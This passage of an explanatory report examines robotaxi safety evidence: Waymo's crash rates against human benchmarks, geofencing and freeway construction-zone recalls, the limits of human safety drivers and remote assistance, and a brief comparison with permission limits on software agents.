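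Some of these percentages are more certain than others. If we treat the human rate as exact, 183 crashes give a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 85% fewer injury crashes. The 95% reduction is based on only three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Its interval runs from 85% to 99%, so a few more crashes could change it noticeably.

Earlier studies found similar reductions. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) was the first large comparison by Waymo's researchers and covered the company's driverless record up to that point. Their later paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and found the largest improvement in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Both papers appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The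 reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on studies of insurance claims. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, did its own analysis in July 2026, described in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026).

| Study | Driverless miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 7.1 million | 80% fewer injury crashes |
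| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25 million | 92% fewer injury claims |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Waymo | 170 million | 82% fewer injury crashes |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | 82% fewer injury crashes |

The five studies share many of the same miles, so they don't confirm the result independently. But the reduction in injury crashes has stayed close to 80% while the mileage grew almost fortyfold and Waymo entered new cities. Any rare situations the larger fleet has met haven't raised its injury rate towards the human one.

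The insurance studies are useful because they don't depend on whether anyone called the police. They count claims that other people make against a driver's insurer, so they roughly measure the harm the driver is responsible for. An early study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. The 25-million-mile study also compared Waymo with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment than the average car, and still found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo.

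Waymo's cars have avoided some kinds of crash much better than others. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected at the human rate, and two single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72 expected. But they had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, and these now make up nearly half of their injury crashes.

In most of these crashes, the other driver probably hit the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but that other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often. Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) found the same imbalance across all companies' driverless cars. In the more serious rear-end crashes, these cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal. Better software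 can prevent only some of the crashes that other people cause.

### How the human benchmark is built

Most disputes about these percentages are about the crash rate for human drivers. Until June 2025 Waymo had to report even a scrape to the federal road safety regulator. The threshold is now closer to the one for human drivers, but companies still report crashes more reliably than people, who often don't report them at all, so comparing raw crash reports would make Waymo look much worse than it is.

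Waymo's researchers estimate human crash rates from police records of crashes in the counties where its cars operate and official estimates of how far people drive there. They exclude freeways and count vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A company's fleet is like one of those drivers, so dividing crashes by everyone's miles would make human drivers look about twice as safe as they are.

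The federal regulator estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so the researchers raise the human injury rate to allow for this. They also give more weight to the parts of each county where Waymo drives most. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, rather than 82%. The airbag comparison doesn't use that adjustment and also shows an 82% reduction.

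Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 federal reports from several companies, covering July 2021 to December 2024, to 977 separate incidents. They then read the descriptions and removed incidents that weren't really crashes, happened off public roads or involved a human driving. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, disregarding the car's expensive sensors and the company's fame. At least two of the three researchers had to agree. They judged 22% to be reportable or possibly reportable, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars. Those cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers did.

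The two methods disagree sharply about individual cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports crash rates 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and only 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin, where there were few crashes to count, the rate was 4% above the human one. Waymo's own analysis shows the largest reduction among those four cities in San Francisco, with 90% fewer injury crashes.

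The studies cover different years and different kinds of crash, but the benchmark probably explains much of the gap. IIHS compared Waymo's cars with drivers across the whole urban area, including its quieter suburbs. Waymo weights its human benchmark towards the busy streets where its cars drive. This gives a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, more than three times the human rate in Phoenix, while the rate for Waymo's cars is nearly the same in both cities. The weighted comparison seems fairer, but the size of Waymo's advantage in any one city depends on the method.

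### Objections to the record

Waymo employees wrote most of these studies, and the company has an interest in the results. Peer review and public data help, since other researchers can download the crash list and mileage and repeat the calculation. The IIHS result is better evidence because IIHS built its own benchmark and judged the crashes itself, but it still relied on Waymo for the mileage and on the companies for the crash descriptions.

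The companies' written descriptions of crashes may be slanted. Jang used an AI model to classify the crash reports from these descriptions. In 26 crashes, the separately recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. The model recognised only seven of them, even though it was told to go by the points of contact alone. Jang concludes that it had picked up the companies' framing. This is a reason to be wary of any finding about who caused a crash, but it has little bearing on findings about whether someone got hurt or an airbag went off.

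Another objection is that Waymo drives on easier roads. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' complaint that the cars travel only on city streets the company has mapped in advance. That limits where the results apply but doesn't make the comparison unfair, because the human drivers in the benchmark used the same kinds of street in the same places. City streets also have more crashes per mile than quiet suburban ones. Still, the benchmark can't match the time of day, and Waymo's cities so far have had hardly any snow. The figures also don't yet cover freeways, where crashes happen at higher speeds.

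Empty cars also distort the injury comparison, though less obviously, because a Waymo with nobody inside has no occupant to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least one. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, against 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang looked only at driverless cars with people in them, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. If leaving out empty cars raised the injury rate by the same ratio across Waymo's whole record, its injury crashes would be about 72% below the human rate instead of 82%. This estimate is rough because cars with passengers also drive different routes at different times than empty ones.

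Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag result is the stronger reply because it suggests that the cars have far fewer violent collisions, and that driving without passengers exaggerates the safety benefit but doesn't account for all of it.

A fourth complaint is that the average human driver is too low a bar, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The average is the right comparison for judging what happens to road safety when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic. But it doesn't show whether a Waymo drives better than a careful person, which many passengers would like to know.

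### What is known about deaths?

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports for any company's driverless or supervised Level 4 cars between July 2021 and December 2024. Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period. At the national rate from the RAND calculation, human drivers would cause an average of about half a death over that distance, so cars as deadly as human drivers would still have a 58% chance of causing no deaths. The absence of deaths was reassuring, but it was almost no evidence that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers.

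Waymo's mileage has since grown more than fivefold, but the company counts deaths together with serious injuries, so its figures don't show whether any of those three crashes was fatal. Waymo says it still has too few miles to analyse deaths alone. At the end of June, it had driven just under the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's rule requires even with a perfect record.

Waymo's researchers found indirect evidence of a lower death rate by reconstructing fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating what would have happened if the company's software had been driving one of the cars. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. A simulation by the company that makes the software is weaker evidence than real miles, especially as it includes only dangers that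 human drivers have already met and so can't reveal fatal mistakes that only software would make. Together with the large fall in serious injuries, it still makes a lower death rate likely.

### What Tesla's data allow

No comparable analysis exists for Tesla. The federal regulator requires companies to report crashes of automated cars but not the cars' mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but IIHS notes that the other companies don't, which makes it impossible to know how often their vehicles crash.

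Tesla's 10 million "autonomous" miles don't solve this, because the total may include supervised ones. At the human rate in Waymo's cities, 10 million miles would produce about 38 injury crashes, and at Waymo's rate about seven. A rough count would show which rate Tesla's cars were closer to, if the company separated its driverless miles from its supervised ones and listed them by city.

Tesla's customers have driven much further with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but with a human watching the road. Their crash rate doesn't show how often the software would crash on its own, because nobody can tell from it how many mistakes the human caught.

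## How does limiting where a car may drive make the problem easier?

A company can make a driverless car fail less often without improving its software, by keeping the car out of the conditions it handles worst. The conditions in which the car is allowed to drive are called its operational design domain, and every robotaxi service has one.

### What the limits cover

California requires companies to put the domain in writing. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) contains the broad domain that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved in November 2025. The cars may use freeways, city streets, rural roads, car parks and driveways, at any speed limit and any time of day. They may drive in any rain or fog, but not when snow or ice covers much of the road. The main restriction is that they may drive only in parts of northern and southern California.

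Waymo stays well inside these limits. The March 2025 version included freeways about eight months before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public. Waymo can also tighten the limits for some or all of its cars at any time, for instance in certain weather or around particular road features.

Limits on location, road type and time are easy to enforce because the car's computer already has that information, so its route-planning software can leave out every road beyond the geofence. Limits on weather and roadworks are harder to enforce because the company or the car has to detect them. Staff can watch the forecast, but if a car runs into snow halfway through a trip, its own sensors have to detect it. Waymo designed its cars to respond by reaching a "minimal risk condition", which usually means pulling over somewhere safe and stopping.

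That response fails if the car misjudges what is in front of it. On faster roads, Waymo's cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the federal road safety regulator. Waymo had no finished software fix, so it restricted where and when the cars could drive. NHTSA recorded that by 20 April 2026 Waymo had tightened the weather limits and updated the maps on every affected car. A month later, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas during extreme weather. SFist (2026) linked the suspension partly to cars driving into flooded areas.

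### How much a limit can achieve

Suppose a car has 20 serious failures in a million miles, spread as in this invented example.

| Conditions | Miles | Failures | Failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| City streets | 700,000 | 4 | 5.7 |
| Freeways | 250,000 | 10, all in work zones | 40 |
| Snow | 50,000 | 6 | 120 |
| All driving | 1,000,000 | 20 | 20 |

Keeping the car off freeways and out of snow removes 16 of the 20 failures, or 80%, with no change to the software. The failure rate per mile falls by only 71% because the car also drives 300,000 fewer miles. At the pace Karpathy remembers from Tesla, engineers would need about a year to get the same improvement from the software.

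Limiting where a car may drive makes it less useful. All ten freeway failures happen in work zones, but to exclude only those zones, the company must know where they are or the car must reliably recognise them. Otherwise the company has to exclude every freeway mile, including the great majority that the car drives well.

A small area also makes testing more productive. If 100 test cars each drive 100 miles a day, they can cover 1,000 miles of streets ten times a day. They would need more than a year to cover America's roughly 4 million miles of road once. In the small area, the cars meet a confusing junction often enough for engineers to find and fix the problem. Hazards that could appear on any road, such as a fallen mattress, are about as rare there as anywhere else.

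Detailed maps help in a similar way by recording features such as lane edges, kerbs, traffic lights and speed limits, so the car doesn't have to work everything out at first sight. The car can also find its exact position by comparing the map with its sensor readings. Before Waymo runs cars without a driver in a new area, it checks the local traffic rules, updates the software where necessary and tests the cars there. The company describes its technology as "highly transferable", but its statement of the operating domain gives no maximum failure rate that the cars must meet before it removes the safety drivers.

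A map is least useful where the road has changed since the map was made. Staff can add a planned closure in advance if they hear about it, but they can't do this for a sudden one. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes a partial remedy. Emergency officials can send a company a temporary boundary, and its cars must leave or avoid the area within two minutes.

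### From Phoenix to freeways

The Phoenix suburbs where Waymo first opened to the public have wide streets and mostly dry weather. San Francisco was much denser, and California also required two approvals. The DMV must be satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk on the road. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) then reviews a passenger safety plan, which covers matters such as how riders find the right car, how they reach staff and what happens if someone threatens them. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates.

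| Area added | DMV approval | Approval for paid driverless rides |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | By December 2022 | August 2023 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 2024 | March 2024 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | March 2025 | May 2025 |
| More of northern and southern California, including San Diego | November 2025 | August 2026 |

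For the latest expansion, the commission's staff also asked how Waymo would keep unaccompanied children out of its cars and protect riders during a major disruption. An area can therefore stay outside the service for reasons that have little to do with how well the software drives.

Airports need separate permission because each airport controls its own roads and pick-up kerbs. Waymo was serving San Francisco's airport by May 2026. Waymo's operating domain in California still excludes snow. This is its first winter with public riders in Denver, where heavy snow is common.

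### What went wrong on freeways?

Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) relays the journalist Andrew Hawkins's observation that Waymo has found freeways harder than city streets. Engineers had long expected the opposite, since freeways have no jaywalkers and no left turns across oncoming traffic. In November 2025, Waymo became the first company in the United States to offer the public driverless freeway rides, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*, but within a year it had stopped them twice.

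NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one occasion on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April when Waymo's cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo blamed software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces a post by a passenger who felt "utterly helpless" as the car went through cones, swerved around trucks and sped away from the police.

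Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and later recalled 3,871 cars. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Every car had it by 29 June. Waymo reported that it began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, but Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, dated the return to the end of July. The dates probably differ because Waymo tested the cars before it let riders back on.

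In the autumn the cars started entering closed lanes again. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, cites a second recall notice that lists at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes, and a few days later three cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed. This was apparently the incident at a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, that led to California's order. However, Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the Burlingame incident to 5 November, the day before the update. Including the spring incidents, there were at least 24 in seven months.

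Around the same time, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which Highway Patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. An officer swerved in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating cars without a human driver on California freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the DMV's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety", which was based on cars repeatedly entering active work zones, even after corrections made after May. By 17 November, when the order became public, Waymo had also paused freeway rides in its other markets. It continued to carry passengers on city streets and to test on freeways with trained drivers at the wheel.

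Before its cars can return to California freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in their domain, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV has not set a date for their return. Waymo filed a recall over the closed lanes on 19 November, but Rivers had no fix to report at the end of the month.

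Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn closures, so these incidents, like those with school buses, aren't in its injury figures. They were still dangerous. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 65 miles an hour needs nearly seven times as much room to brake as one at 25. Stopping safely is also harder on a freeway, where a stationary car can cause a crash.

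Incidents still occurred after the summer update, so it didn't solve the problem. The update may have helped, but judging that requires knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove before and after it.

### Is a geofenced car really autonomous?

For years Tesla opposed relying on detailed maps and mapped areas, arguing that a car that needs them hasn't solved driving in general. Its driver assistance works across most of the country, but only with a human watching. Its robotaxi service in Austin also started inside a boundary. A company that relies less on maps still has to test its cars, station staff and get permission somewhere first.

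A geofenced robotaxi is autonomous for its passengers, because nobody in the car has to be ready to take over. The general problem of driving anywhere is still unsolved. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as Waymo has expanded, its cars have kept meeting situations they can't handle. It is useful to ask whether a boundary marks something the software can't do or only a place where the company hasn't started yet.

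Waymo's city boundaries mostly do not reflect a need to tune its software to particular streets. Nearly three years passed between its public launch in the Phoenix suburbs and its approval to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, but in September 2026 it admitted its first public riders in three cities at once. Its injury crash rate also stayed far below the human rate as it added cities. Neither would be likely if the software worked only on streets that engineers had tuned it for.

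Familiarity with an area wasn't enough to prevent the freeway construction-zone incidents in the spring, which happened around Phoenix and San Francisco, where Waymo has some of its longest experience. The software had trouble with a kind of situation that Waymo can expect to meet in every city it enters.

### Would the same approach work for software agents?

Karpathy wrote in his January 2024 essay, *Self-driving as a case study for AGI*, that he expects AI to automate jobs the way robotaxis are automating driving, fully in some settings first and then in more.

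Developers can restrict software agents in similar ways. A code sandbox lets an agent write and run programs in isolation from the systems that customers use. Developers might allow another agent only a few actions, such as looking up an order, refunding up to $50 and passing a case to a person.

Restrictions of this kind can be easier to enforce than most of a car's. An agent with no access to a payment system can't make a payment, however badly it has misunderstood its task, so this restriction works like a geofence. An instruction to handle only routine complaints is more like the rule against driving in snow, because the agent has to recognise when a complaint isn't routine. If it misreads a complaint, it will probably also misjudge whether the complaint is routine, just as Waymo's cars couldn't avoid work zones they didn't recognise. Losses from permitted actions can also add up. For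 example, a thousand mistaken $50 refunds cost $50,000.

Karpathy's pattern should hold best for work that comes in separate pieces, each of which fits entirely inside the limits. Taxi rides are like this, since a company can decline a trip that crosses the boundary, but many office tasks aren't. Suppose a task has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of needing only permitted actions. If the steps are independent, the agent can finish about 35% of such tasks (0.9^10) without a person stepping in. Raising the chance to 99% per step would let it finish about 90%, but the developer would have to grant more permissions, and each one gives the agent another way to do damage.

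## Why do people fail as supervisors of automated cars?

Driver assistance systems and self-driving cars being tested both rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Google tried this with its employees and gave it up, while Tesla sells cars that depend on it. People are poor at this job, and they tend to get worse at it as the software improves.

### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they don't know how to automate. Operators then have to do the hardest part of the job, taking over when something has gone wrong, after automation has removed their chance to practise.

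Manual skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may be a beginner again when it fails. Understanding the current situation also takes time. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A driver who looks up from a phone may have only a second to understand what the car is doing. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

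The other difficulty is attention. Bainbridge wrote that it is "impossible" for even a highly motivated person to keep watching something on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. She was relying on work by Norman Mackworth, who had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and respond when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed roughly one in six double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. "Impossible" is too strong, since Mackworth's volunteers still caught most of the jumps, but a driver who missed a quarter of a car's serious mistakes would soon crash.

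Better software can make a supervised car more dangerous if the driver pays less attention as a result. The crash rate depends on how often the software fails and how often the driver misses the failure. Suppose one car makes a serious mistake every 100 miles, and its wary driver misses one in a thousand of them. That car crashes every 100,000 miles. A better car makes a serious mistake only every 10,000 miles, but its driver has stopped paying attention and misses one in five, so it crashes every 50,000 miles. The second car crashes twice as often even though its software is a hundred times more reliable. These numbers are invented, and a real driver's attention might fall less steeply.

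Researchers have also measured how long people take to resume control after a car alerts them. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, put 26 drivers in a simulator and prompted them to take over when there was no emergency. The drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds and were typically slower if they had been reading. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of 2.7 seconds. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 260 feet in 2.7 seconds and almost half a mile in 26.

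In these experiments, an alarm alerted the drivers when they needed to take over. Someone supervising a driver assistance system often gets no alarm, because the software hasn't detected its own mistake. They have to notice the problem themselves, and the takeover time starts only after that.

### Google's commuters

In 2012 Google lent its automated Lexus cars to employees who volunteered to use them on the freeway part of their commute, according to Fortune (2015). The volunteers still had to be ready to drive. Waymo's own account of the trial (2016) describes one who, while the car was going 65 miles an hour, turned around to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone.

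Videos from inside the cars showed people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones, as Dave (2017) reported in *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, called the findings "pretty scary" and explained that people found it hard to take over once they had lost track of what was happening around them. CleanTechnica quotes him recalling that, a couple of days after the napping incident, the company decided to work only on cars that needed no human intervention. Waymo had considered features to keep drivers engaged, but it came to see the handover from car to driver as the problem.

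These are anecdotes from a company that went on to promote driverless cars, and they don't show how often the volunteers looked away. Google's decision to abandon the freeway system is better evidence, because that product was much closer to sale than a driverless car. The decision also helps to explain the delay, because once Google had ruled out relying on the driver, it couldn't release a freeway system and improve it gradually. It first had to build a car that needed no supervision, at least within one mapped area.

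### Tempe, 18 March 2018

An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg at about 10pm as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, although news reports described the death as the first involving a fully autonomous car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

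| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that she will stay out of the car's path | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
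| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in its path, too late to steer round, and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and starts to plan a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | | The car hits Herzberg at 39 miles an hour |

The sensors worked, but the software failed to predict where Herzberg was going because it discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them.

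Uber's engineers deliberately made the software wait one second before braking. They worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason, so they gave the software time to check and the human time to act. The software did not alert the human during that second. Afterwards it would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash, not just to make the impact less severe.

Uber had also disabled the collision warning and automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, because Uber's radar used the same frequencies as Volvo's and Volvo hadn't designed the brakes to prioritize commands from two systems. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, which assumed perfect sensors, the factory system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

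This left Vasquez as the main protection. Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record what the system did. It then fitted a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person, which also let it run more cars. Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put the phone, including 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

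The investigators attributed Vasquez's distraction to automation complacency, which means paying too little attention to an automated system, usually because it seldom fails. That may be generous, because she chose to put on a show. But she had already completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and few people would watch television while driving an ordinary car. Uber also caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, even though supervisors rarely looked at the videos from inside the cars. It fired nine and retrained nine.

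Prosecutors declined to charge Uber (Fox News, *Uber driver behind the wheel in fatal self-driving vehicle crash pleads guilty*, 2023) and in September 2020 charged only Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Her lawyers argued that she had been looking at Uber's staff messaging app while the show played on another phone, and that the company should share the blame. The law journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in her position to respond instantly. It usually isn't, but Vasquez had several seconds to respond and let nearly all of them pass.

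### Tesla's Autopilot

Vasquez had at least three weeks of training and a camera pointed at her, but Tesla's customers get neither training nor a supervisor. Autopilot, the company's older driver assistance system, keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car in front while the owner watches. The first known American death involving Autopilot came in May 2016, when Joshua Brown's Tesla hit a truck in Williston, Florida. According to Just Auto, the NTSB found that the system's design let him stop paying attention for long periods and use it in ways Tesla had warned against. The NTSB later identified driver inattention and overreliance again in a crash in Culver City, California.

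In April 2024 the road safety regulator, NHTSA, published a review of 956 reported Tesla crashes. It set aside about half of them for reasons such as missing data or another driver's fault. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid it or soften the impact. In the Benavides case in 2025, a Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible for one such crash. The review shows that drivers often failed as a safeguard in the way Bainbridge's argument predicts. It didn't compare crashes with miles driven, so it doesn't show that Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall.

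In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars because their controls might not do enough to keep drivers attentive. The remedy was a software update with more prominent alerts and stricter checks. Four months later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry after crashes in cars that already had the update. The agency also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse that part.

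More warnings may not fix the problem, because drivers learn how little they have to do to satisfy the system. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on 14 people who together drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot and received 3,858 warnings to pay attention, about one every three miles. Over time they responded faster, so the warnings escalated less often, but they also spent more time on other activities. The study was small, but it suggests that a system that checks for a hand on the wheel can train drivers to put a hand there without watching the road much more.

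### Did Waymo remove the driver or only move them?

Karpathy told Patel that a robotaxi's empty driver's seat is "a little bit deceiving" because companies have moved the person to somewhere the passenger can't see. He added that he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system.

Waymo says that its software does the driving at all times and that remote staff only give it information. A worker might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a way around an obstacle, and the software can reject the suggestion. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Slotkin describes sitting in a Waymo behind a construction dumpster. The car started moving just before an agent came on the line, so he still doesn't know whether the agent helped.

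The company told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time, some of them in the Philippines, for about 3,000 cars. That is one worker for every 43 cars, too few to watch each car continuously. In California, Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times last summer, or about 73 times an hour. Waymo had at least 2,100 cars in the state, so each car stopped for help about once every 29 hours. If each stop took two minutes of a worker's time, two or three people could handle the average load for the whole state. The load is probably higher, since a car may also request help without stopping.

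Karpathy is therefore right that the service depends on people, but "moved" overstates how much of the driver's work they still do. A safety driver has to notice the car's mistake and correct it within seconds, while a remote worker responds when the car requests help. If the worker is slow, the car usually waits. This avoids most of the vigilance problem, but it doesn't protect people when the software misjudges a hazard, as it did in the freeway construction zones.

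### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated each dead signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff before crossing.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But requests arrived faster than staff could clear them. Several cars at a time stood at the same junctions with their hazard lights flashing, while human drivers honked and drove around them.

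A small staff can serve a large fleet only if the cars need help at different times. Suppose the staff can clear ten requests a minute but fifteen arrive every minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to request help will wait half an hour. The backlog grows even if every worker makes perfect decisions. Stopped cars can also block others, which may then need help too.

Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who supports driverless cars, emphasises that nobody crashed or got hurt, and treats the episode mainly as a failure to make a safe system feel safe. That understates the problem, because a blocked junction can delay an ambulance, which is especially bad during a blackout. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, describes a similar earlier failure in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. Twenty Cruise cars lost their connection to the remote operations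 centre and jammed a street. In that case more staff wouldn't have helped, because the cars couldn't reach them.

Waymo responded to the blackout by giving its cars information about power cuts, so they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out with fewer confirmations from staff. This reduces staff workload by giving the software more responsibility, which is safe only if it handles those junctions well. The 7,000 crossings without a crash are modest evidence that it does.

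### Tesla's safety monitors

The Tesla employees who rode as safety monitors in its first Austin robotaxis sat in the front passenger seat, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. A person there can grab the wheel but can't easily reach the brake pedal, so it was an odd place for someone who might have to make an emergency stop. By December 2025 Tesla had reported seven crashes of these supervised cars to the regulator, according to InsideEVs. It is hard to judge the software from that number, because nobody outside the company knows how many crashes the monitors prevented or whether a driver in the usual seat would have prevented more.

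Tesla began removing the safety monitors on 22 January 2026, in only "a few" cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). The head of its AI team said the share of unmonitored cars would grow. The unmonitored fleet seemed to be stalling or even shrinking earlier in the summer, but by 20 August a crowd-sourced tracker had recorded 170 Austin rides in two weeks, in 54 cars, all without a monitor, Bonk reported. If those rides were typical, fewer than 2% of all rides still had a monitor (3 divided by 170, by the rule of three), though volunteers' rides aren't a random sample.

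Removing the monitors made the cars driverless, but how much remote help they get is unknown. The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* points out that Tesla doesn't disclose how often remote staff intervene or how many cars each of them covers. It also describes an incident that August in which a car crept back and forth in front of a row of plastic posts, which had been there since 2024, and then drove through them. An observer can't tell whether the software drove through on its own or a remote worker approved it.

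### When supervision works

Bainbridge's advice for industrial plants depends on how much time the operator has to respond to a failure. If a process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong, a human can handle the failure. If there are only seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. Most driving emergencies leave only seconds. A car that can stop safely and request help gives people more time to deal with some of them, which is why remote assistance works better on a city street than on a freeway. Supervision is also easier for people who approve a software agent's actions before it takes them, since the agent can usually wait.

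Safety drivers can also do the job if the company expects their attention to lapse and plans for it. After the Tempe crash, Uber put two people in each car again, limited time at the wheel to four hours a shift, installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. These changes were sensible, but Uber first tested them on a one-mile loop at up to 25 miles an hour, which was far too easy a test to show how well they worked.

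Supervision is probably most dependable early in development, when the software fails often enough to keep the driver alert and practiced. Artificial failures could do the same later, but Bainbridge warned that operators would then stop trusting the system. Too little trust can itself hurt performance. She cites an experiment in which operators did worse with a computer's help because they still made every decision themselves and had to check the computer as well.

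## Would one learned system have got there sooner than hand-built modules?

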